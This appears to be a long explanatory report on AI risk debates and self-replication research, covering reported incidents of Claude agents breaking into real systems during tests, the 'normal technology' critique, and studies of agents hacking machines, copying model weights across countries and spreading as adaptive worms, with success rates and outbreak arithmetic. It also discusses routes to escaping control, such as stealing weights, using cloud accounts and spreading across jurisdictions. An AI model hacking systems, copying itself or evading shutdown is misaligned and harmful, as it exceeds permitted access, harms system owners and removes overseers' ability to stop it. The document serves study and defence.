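In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It described these as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it stressed alignment instead. According to Hall, the company now said that mistakes in the test setups had given the models access, and that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use it. Each incident needed both causes, so fixing either one would have prevented it. Much of the disagreement over whether the July cases were about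 security or alignment is about which of the two people can fix more reliably as agents improve.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, make a philosophical version of the charge in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They argue that the feared machine is a contradiction, because it is intelligent enough to defeat humanity yet cannot notice that carrying out its instructions literally has become absurd. They think that questioning a plan when it runs into obstacles in the world is part of general intelligence. A chess engine never evaluates whether winning is worthwhile, but it also only ever handles legal chess positions. Language models, in their view, are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the context has begun and cannot recognize that the story itself is absurd. On this reading, the July attack shows the limit of AI's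 generality.

The argument would be reassuring if only a fully general intelligence could be dangerous. But the July agents broke into a company, and Archer and Suhendra say those agents were not fully general. If hacking skill can keep growing without any ability to reconsider a plan, the result is a machine that is both powerful and heedless, which is not a contradiction. A machine that could question its instructions would not necessarily settle on goals that people like, either. Archer and Suhendra also say that AI still poses risks.

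### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed version of the skeptical position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is minor.

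Their central argument is that a capability changes little until people put it to use, which takes time. Somebody has to build a product around it and satisfy regulators, and organizations have to change how they work. The same delays protect against catastrophe. A company or an army will give a system control of something important only after it has proved reliable on less important work, and a system that followed orders in a dangerously literal way would fail those early trials.

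The slow-adoption argument answers some of the three claims much better than others. Officials have to adopt an AI adviser before it can steer them, so slow adoption is an obstacle to steering a nation. It is hardly an obstacle to spreading, because a system that breaks into computers doesn't need their owners to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recognize this limit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that an attacker can skip slow organizational change, so the danger from misuse depends on the "offense-defense balance", meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

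The July attack led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to revise their theory. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they agree with security specialists that OpenAI protected itself inadequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they reject the idea that decades-old security practice is therefore enough. They consider "AI control", the work of limiting and monitoring what agents can do whatever their aims, an unsolved problem that will need more investment as agents improve. They think extra money would achieve more there than in alignment research. They consider action urgent because widespread AI-driven hacking might soon be possible, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

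They list three errors in their earlier thinking. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at a particular skill such as hacking. The first two errors weaken a central part of the original argument. Early trials were supposed to stop a badly behaved system before anyone gave it power, but the July agents did their damage during a trial.

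They argue that their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The agents' bad behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. If later systems follow the same pattern, society will get warnings before a disaster. The July attack gives this some support, but people can count only the incidents they discover, and they would miss an agent that hid its traces well.

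The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, rejects most of the framework. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly through society, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments can give "speculative" risks a lower priority. The dispute over control is the most important for the three claims, because a badly aligned system's aims matter much less if people can reliably contain it. But if a more capable system can defeat its monitors, containment only postpones the problem.

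### People as the danger

When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to keep "bad actors" from using it for bad things, Fortune (2023) reports. This part of his worry doesn't require a machine with aims of its own, because people supply the motive. Scenarios about rogue AI have most trouble explaining where the AI's motive would come from.

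People have already tried to use AI for harm, as in the Chinese-linked hacking campaign of 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its AI for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. One user asked for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, progressively more harmful. Such work could also serve vaccine research, so the request doesn't prove bad intent. ABC News reports that people remain in charge throughout the biological attack that RAND's researchers describe. Even Aguirre, who fears autonomous spread, told Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, whereas a ransomware gang or a hostile state would have one.

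Other critics focus on company leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor worried in 2025 about terrorism and cyberwarfare, but thought the most common harm would be exploitative business practices that widen inequality. Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that the problems AI causes are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a debate between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

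Present harms are not evidence against future ones, so the complaint that future risks distract from present harms can only be about attention and political effort. The evidence for that complaint is mixed. The alarm in September also brought more support for regulation, and Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

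If people are the main danger, it makes sense to protect what they would attack. Kapoor and Narayanan call this resilience. It means spreading defenses across society, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster, so that no single failure is decisive. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that is far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

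They also call government action "extraordinary", and in need of a stronger justification, when it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this test Sanders's ban would be extraordinary because it responds to harms that have not yet happened. Where the feared harm is misuse by outsiders, it would also burden those who are not directly responsible. It would not bypass normal lawmaking, since Congress would have to enact it.

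The journalist Derek Thompson is less confident that society can prepare. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) addresses the argument that AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson replies that AI develops abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies restricting what companies can release. This is a serious problem for resilience, because hospitals and software companies cannot easily build defenses against an ability nobody expected.

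The misuse position is a weaker argument against a halt than its supporters sometimes suppose. Criminals can use only the models that somebody has built, so stopping work on stronger ones would limit criminals too. But a halt would also deprive defenders of better tools, and it would do nothing about open-weight models already on people's computers. Ortutay notes that Google could strengthen its defenses against AI attacks, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. That difference is a reason to release new models more slowly or to give them to defenders first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

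The remedies conflict more sharply when the suspected wrongdoers are the people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent concentrations of power, which they think often means making powerful AI more widely available. Wide availability would weaken a monopolist, but it would also help criminals. A single supervised international project would have the opposite effects. So even if people are the danger, the right measures depend on which people.

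Misuse could also bring about the runaway scenario without a misaligned AI to start it. A criminal might order an agent to spread and then find that nobody, including the criminal, could recall it.

### Who gains from alarm

Many critics suspect that alarm about AI helps the companies that build it. Houser (2026) argues in *The Other AIs* that talk of unprecedented power creates awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown may even help certain companies. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruiting points to another benefit, since some talented people want to work on what they believe is the most important problem in the world.

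The incentive is a good reason not to treat an executive's fear as evidence, and to examine closely any rule that would burden newcomers more than established companies. It doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because companies can also profit from accurate warnings, as drug companies do when they warn about serious diseases.

Companies also have reasons to play dangers down. Admitting that an agent broke into somebody else's servers invites lawsuits and regulation, and Anthropic's first explanation, that its incidents were mainly operational, was the more comfortable one for a company that sells AI models. The critics have interests too, since security companies do well when customers see AI incidents as security problems. Commercial interest can explain statements in either direction, so readers cannot use it to judge which are true.

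Warnings from people who have left their jobs are harder to attribute to marketing. Coxon left his, as did Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind since early 2025 and announced his departure in September. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Hinton had already left Google when he said that developers should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

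These departures are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and Sharp's complaint is that the field consists of sincere zealots in an echo chamber. People who choose to work on AI safety were often worried before they started, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. A concession from a skeptic is more informative. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are planning a book on AI as a normal technology, have conceded that they underestimated how quickly AI could become good at hacking, but not that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

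### Where the sides part

Six questions separate the two sides. Evidence could narrow the first five, while the last is partly a question of values.

- Can an AI system put a working copy of itself on a computer that its developer does not control, without human help and against real defenses? Air and colleagues managed it with an open model and easy targets, so the dispute is about the largest models and well-defended machines.
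- Could the copies survive? Aguirre imagines a system that nobody notices or can unplug. Sharp expects people to have some recourse, and Thickstun doubts that enough suitable hardware exists.
- Would a system do any of this without being told to, and keep going after its task was over? If Misra is right, the behavior should change when the rewards change. Cotra's scenario needs aims that outlast any one task.
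- Can AI change what people believe and do by more than skilled human persuaders can, and does the change last? Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.
- Would officials give an AI system enough authority to steer a government? Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly and test it first. Cotra thinks they may come to depend on it fully.
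- Who has to prove what before a government acts? Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions based on predicted harm need an especially strong justification. Soares, who compared AI to a bridge whose safety engineers dispute, would put the burden on the builders.

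## Whether AI can copy itself onto other computers

To test whether an AI agent can put a working copy of a model on another computer, researchers can tell it to try. In March 2024 Bengio, Hinton and other scientists drew a red line, signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance (quoted in Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*). In December 2024 *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan, reported that two open-weight models had crossed it. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*. The team then tested 32 systems for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and 11 succeeded. Some of those had only 14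 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer.

The target was a container, a closed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agents got in by completing a login that the team had set up on its own network, so they did not have to hack anything. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a review of the first paper on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the agents copied themselves onto another file system and that this plausibly crossed the line. The reviewer adds that researchers now need to ask what kinds of red line there are.

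OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models, which failed. Their tasks were partly different from those Pan's team used. DeepMind's, for example, required an agent to start a machine on Google's commercial cloud. But Pan's team had also designed its harness to get as much as possible out of each model. A company's finding that its model cannot copy itself holds only for that model in that harness.

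The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from April 2025, divided replication into parts: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's servers, installing a model on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if any one of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also did not test whether a model could do all the parts in sequence, so a good score did not mean that the model could replicate.

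### Palisade's test of hacking and copying together

Palisade published its study on May 7, 2026. Air and colleagues believe it was the first to combine breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. They gave each agent a single prompt that named the target machine and told the agent to break in, obtain login details and install a complete working model and its harness there. The agents got no help after that. The team tried 22 versions of the prompt in more than 1,000 experiments and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

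| Model (release date for commercial models) | Weights it installed | Successes in runs without a refusal | Share | Share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
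| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Because there were few runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6 and about 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but it more than doubles GPT-5.4's success rate.

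Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The improvement came in the steps after hacking the target, which were transferring the weights and getting the copy to work. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but it produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29.

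The break-in was too easy to reveal differences between the three models. The improvement was in the work that followed: moving a very large file, installing the software that runs it and getting the copy to respond. System administrators do this work every day, and a company would find it hard to sell a good coding agent that couldn't do it.

### The chain across four countries

A copy that can make further copies is much more worrying than one that can't. To test whether an AI's copies could do this, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. Each target had a different flaw, and the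 researchers mentioned none of these flaws in the prompt. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

The researchers made the task easier by having the next target always appear under the same name, so no copy had to search for it. One completed chain also shows only that such a chain is possible. Repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B give a better idea of how often it might work. The model succeeded in 19 percent of trials against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third, with each later stage starting from a saved copy that already worked. If those rates held in sequence, an agent with one try at each target would finish all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real agent could try again or move on to another machine.

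### Installing another model is not copying oneself

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its runs, but the model it copied was Qwen3.5-122B. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, and Palisade's test machine reached it over the internet, so the agent could not copy Claude's weights. Any further attack by the copy would depend on Qwen's abilities, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of its own runs against the first target. Claude's rate therefore covers only the first step of any spread. Qwen3.6-27B had a much lower rate, but its result is better evidence that AI can copy itself, because it copied its own weights to the machine it hacked.

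Earlier tests made the same substitution. According to Fudan University's comparison, DeepMind and OpenAI had their agents install Mistral-7B, and the research group METR used GPT-J, both of which are small open models.

To escape, a commercial model would first have to get its own weights off the company's servers, which Palisade did not test. Air and colleagues list this as an extra barrier for a rogue system, along with the specialized hardware that the most capable models may need. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the study's authors, has made a forecast that goes beyond the steps in the experiment. He told *The Guardian* that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

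Installing a different model could still do harm. An agent could pass its plan to Qwen in a prompt, as the agents in the chain did, though Qwen would have different training and weaker skills. Qwen's weights are also publicly available on Hugging Face. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. Blocking large transfers between the two machines would not have prevented this.

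Some agents can be copied without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define an agent built with a framework such as OpenClaw. Anyone who copies those files and connects them to a model has in effect copied the agent. No company could cut off such an agent if it ran on an open-weight model on hijacked hardware.

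A model could also build a successor instead of copying a file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the parent model writes the code that defines and trains its offspring, as well as the offspring's training data. The first experiments used models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, small enough for the researchers to rebuild in every generation. Qwen3.6-27B is more than 20,000 times larger than the largest of these, so the experiments are weak evidence that a leading model could secretly rebuild itself.

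### A worm that chooses its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, went further than Palisade by making an AI worm find its own way through a network. The team, from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other institutions, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The machines had flaws that are common in real companies. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help.

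On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average was about five. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws.

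Not all of those 20 infected machines had a copy of the model, so there were fewer replications in the strict sense than infections. The worm installed the model only on machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. On weaker machines it installed a small program that sent questions to a hijacked machine with a GPU. The distinction matters less to a defender, because a camera that takes orders from a model elsewhere can still attack other machines.

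A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a single flaw, so software updates that repaired it could stop the spread. The Toronto worm works out an attack for each machine, so repairing one flaw blocks only the attacks that use it. The worm also read public security notices during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model had finished training. It found no previously unknown flaws.

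The model was open-weight and small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier researchers had mostly judged such models too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues think the models could reason well enough but lacked specialized knowledge, so they built a harness that supplies it when needed. Much of the worm's ability came from that harness, so the experiment is good evidence of what skilled people could build with a free model, but weaker evidence of what such a model could do alone. Palisade's agents used general-purpose harnesses, and in that respect their success is more surprising.

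The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues describe their test network as a worst case because it was "flat", meaning that no internal barriers separated groups of machines. They expect even basic barriers to limit the worm substantially.

### Newer models and cheaper hardware

Palisade's targets had GPUs made for data centers, which few computers on the internet have. In October 2026 two Anthropic researchers tested whether cheaper hardware would be enough. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified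 tests, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models. In *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战*, Zhang (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

These results seem to conflict with Palisade's, since Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion mark and copied itself in a third of its runs. Hardware probably explains the difference. The target computer in Palisade's test had a capable GPU. A smart oven or a cheap television box has too little memory for a model of that size and may run unfamiliar software, so an attempt to copy can fail in more ways.

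Zhou and Freeman calculate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They expect that small models able to spread among household devices could follow soon after. Both forecasts extrapolate from a trend in simplified tests. Wang Liejun, a security specialist at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told Zhang that the warning is not alarmist in the long run, but that such worms can hardly spread at present and do not yet need to be treated as a serious threat.

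While these results were improving, two companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. The company reduced replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a model's ability to copy itself no longer delays its release.

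### Obedient agents, soft targets and absent defenders

The most common objection is that the agents were following instructions. Palisade told its agents to break in and copy a model, and the Toronto team designed its worm to spread. Both experiments tested whether AI could copy itself, leaving open whether it would try to without being told. But the objection does little to ease concerns about misuse, because a criminal would give the instructions. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals with AI agents than about AI acting on its own.

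Others object that the targets were too easy. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", Futurism reported. Air and colleagues concede much of this. The target machines had no other defenses, and each stored login details where a real web application rarely would. On a real system, an attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the website to the machine running it.

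The Toronto network was a harder test, with a mixture of machines and common real flaws, but its builders had put those flaws there. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents broke into a live company, though they were not looking for somewhere to install a model. These cases provide evidence of AI hacking a real company and of AI copying itself in the laboratory, but none shows it doing both.

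Finding targets may be harder than attacking them. Palisade gave its agents the name of each machine, and the Toronto worm searched a closed network of 33. Air and colleagues think, though they did not test it, that the main obstacle to replication on the open internet is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs.

Nobody was trying to stop the agents either. A defender could have looked for several signs, since the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and running them makes a GPU unusually busy. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move files of that size all the time and that their agents used several methods to transfer them. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a typical company needed ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. That comparison is a little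 unfair, because many intruders try hard to avoid detection and a spreading model is easier to notice. The Toronto worm left consistent traces, but only because its makers chose not to let it hide. No experiment has yet tested whether defenders who are looking for an AI worm can detect one that tries to hide.

### Which steps tests have shown

John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, said in September 2026 that the fears would be more realistic if there were evidence of self-replication. There was already evidence that an AI model can copy itself to another machine. Pan's team had published its first results almost two years earlier, Palisade had published its chain across four countries in May, and the Toronto team had described its worm in June. But Thickstun's doubts were about the leading models, which he said need massive data centers to run, and there he had a stronger case,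 because the models that copied themselves were all much smaller.

| Step | Shown in tests? | Conditions or gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy itself to a machine it may already use | Yes, by Fudan University | Login on the team's own network |
| Break into a machine and install its own weights | Yes, by Air and colleagues | Named target, one easy flaw, suitable GPU |
| Have copies make further copies | Yes, by Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues | Nobody trying to stop them |
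| Find its own targets | Yes, by Guan and colleagues | Within 33 machines, not on the open internet |
| Spread across small, cheap devices | Partly, by Zhou and Freeman | Simplified tests |
| Steal a leading commercial model's weights and run them elsewhere | No | The commercial models installed Qwen |
| Replicate against active defenders | No | |

The commercial models Palisade tested came out by March 2026, so its figures probably understate what current models could do against the same easy targets. More runs of that kind would add little, because Opus 4.6 already succeeded in most of its attempts. An experiment on a realistic company network, with a security team on duty and no list of targets, would be much more informative. No case is yet known outside the laboratory. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in October that no complete malicious program of this kind had yet appeared.

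## Whether copies could survive and take over the internet

Palisade's chain of copies ended when the researchers stopped it, and the Toronto worm never left its laboratory network. On the open internet, computer owners, security companies and police would try to remove the copies, and most machines within reach could not run a capable model. Whether the copies could multiply faster than defenders removed them depends on what the AI installs and where.

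### Three ways to spread

An AI system could put a full working model on every machine it takes over, as Palisade's agents did. Each copy then runs independently, so defenders have to find all of them. But every machine needs suitable GPUs and plenty of disk space.

Alternatively, a few machines with GPUs could run the model and direct many ordinary hijacked devices, as in the Toronto worm. Only 5 of the 33 machines in its test network counted as GPU machines. If one of those 5 went down, the worm redirected the ordinary devices' requests to another, and surviving copies could reinfect machines that had been cleaned. But if defenders disabled every GPU machine, the remaining devices would have no model to plan their attacks. The design therefore doesn't support Guan and colleagues' conclusion that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralize the worm.

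Much therefore depends on how reliably such a worm can set up new GPU machines. Guan and colleagues tested this separately, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. In the main experiments, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model because the team did not have enough chips to give every simulated network its own, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have from a single stolen GPU. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a widely distributed worm might outlive the attacker's servers. It adds that familiar measures still cut off the worm's paths: dividing networks into sections, canceling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching flaws.

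The remaining option is for the AI to run on rented or stolen cloud accounts, as in Aguirre's scenario. The provider supplies the right chips, so the AI does not have to find a badly defended machine that has them. This is also the most practical way to run a very large model outside its developer's data centers, since cloud providers already link many chips together. But the AI needs money or somebody else's login details, and a provider that notices it can close the account and wipe every machine under it. To survive, the AI would have to spread across many accounts, providers and countries. Palisade called its four-country chain a potential jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut down a rogue agent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

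An AI system could combine these methods, for example by renting a few cloud GPUs to control many hijacked cameras. Closing the cloud accounts would leave the cameras infected but with nothing controlling them.

### How much memory a copy needs

A model generally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory required is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. If each weight is stored in 16 bits (two bytes), a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits (half a byte) cuts that to 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

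| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | One 80 GB data-center chip |
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | One good gaming card |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | Two 80 GB data-center chips |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Thirteen 80 GB data-center chips |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-center chips |

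These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A typical home router or security camera has less than one gigabyte of memory, so a capable model can control it but cannot run on it.

A small model could more realistically run on gaming computers. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the gap may be longer in practical work, because developers more often tune small models to particular tests.

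Attackers who can afford more hardware don't have to wait as long. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. An attacker can therefore nearly match a leading model without stealing its weights. But strong open-weight models can be very large. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, far too many to fit on a gaming card.

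John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, said that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host the leading models, but the total capacity is larger than that suggests. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large AI data centers that were running or under construction in July. Their combined computing power equals about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, which could hold more than three million copies of a trillion-weight model at 13 chips per copy. The estimate is crude because it mixes finished and unfinished centers and treats computing power as if it were memory, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds for hardware to be scarce in absolute terms.

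Thickstun's argument about who controls the hardware is better. Much of it sits in buildings whose owners paid a lot for it, have other uses for it and can cut the power. He imagined copies "popping up over in Russia", where Americans could not reach them. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined, so a large model would have few places to run outside the reach of American and Chinese authorities.

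This protection is weakening. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If small models also keep improving, more machines will be able to run a dangerous one, and each machine will be able to do more.

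### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose in each round every copy produces a new one with probability *p*, and defenders then remove a share *d* of all copies. The number of copies changes by a factor of (1 + *p*)(1 − *d*) per round. The outbreak shrinks when that factor is below one, meaning *d* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*).

At Claude Opus 4.6's success rate (*p* = 0.81), spread dies out once defenders remove more than about 45 percent of copies per round. At the rate for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B (*p* = 0.33), the threshold is about 25 percent.

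Those thresholds apply to each round, and a round in Palisade's tests took only 30 to 60 minutes. If defenders removed 45 percent of copies every round, the average copy would last about two rounds, or at most a little over two hours. Companies typically take days to notice an intrusion, so human defenders would lose if the copies never ran out of easy targets.

On the real internet, however, a copy might search for days before finding a suitable machine, which would make *p* tiny. Suppose a copy survives for ten days, the typical detection time that Air and colleagues cite. At 50 minutes a round, that is 288 rounds, so the copy needs only about a 0.35 percent chance of success in each round to replace itself. The outbreak grows if the average copy can find and take over more than one suitable machine in those ten days. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto team measured how many machines a copy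 could find and take over on the open internet, and that number matters more than the 81 percent success rate.

Palisade's public simulator models an outbreak in which nobody removes copies and targets never run out. It uses the measured success rates and copying times, and in one run Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The formula gives nearly the same number when *p* is 0.81, *d* is zero and there are 16 rounds of 45 minutes, since 1.81 to the power of 16 is about 13,000. If defenders removed 10 percent of copies per round, the total would be about 2,500. At 30 percent it would be 44, and at 50 percent the number of copies would shrink.

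The assumption of unlimited targets would fail within a day. After another twelve hours at the same rate, there would be about 176 million copies. At two H100s each, they would need several times more chips than exist. Real outbreaks slow down much earlier, as the easy targets run out. The Toronto worm added machines at a roughly steady rate at first, then slowed as the harder targets remained.

The simulated total also holds only if every copy is as capable as Opus. But the copies that Opus installed were of Qwen3.5-122B, whose success rate was only 19 percent. If a single Opus agent kept attacking while its Qwen copies spread at their lower rate, the same 16 rounds would produce about 66 copies. Palisade's researchers describe the simulation as an upper limit. According to The Decoder, they also warn that strong defenses would stop most real attempts immediately.

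### How earlier worms and botnets ended

In November 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that infected about 6,000 computers by the usual estimate, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. University programmers analyzed it and distributed fixes within days. Some institutions had disconnected their networks to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the fixes.

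The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The infected machines checked a long list of web addresses, which changed every day, for instructions. Microsoft, other companies and the internet's naming authorities formed a group that registered or blocked those addresses in advance, which largely cut the worm's makers off from the infected machines. The group could not clean the machines, and many stayed infected for years.

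In 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of machines within days. The worm checked a web address before running and shut down if it got an answer. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found the address in the worm's code and stopped most of the damage by registering it. Guan and colleagues point out that in this case too, a patch had been available for months.

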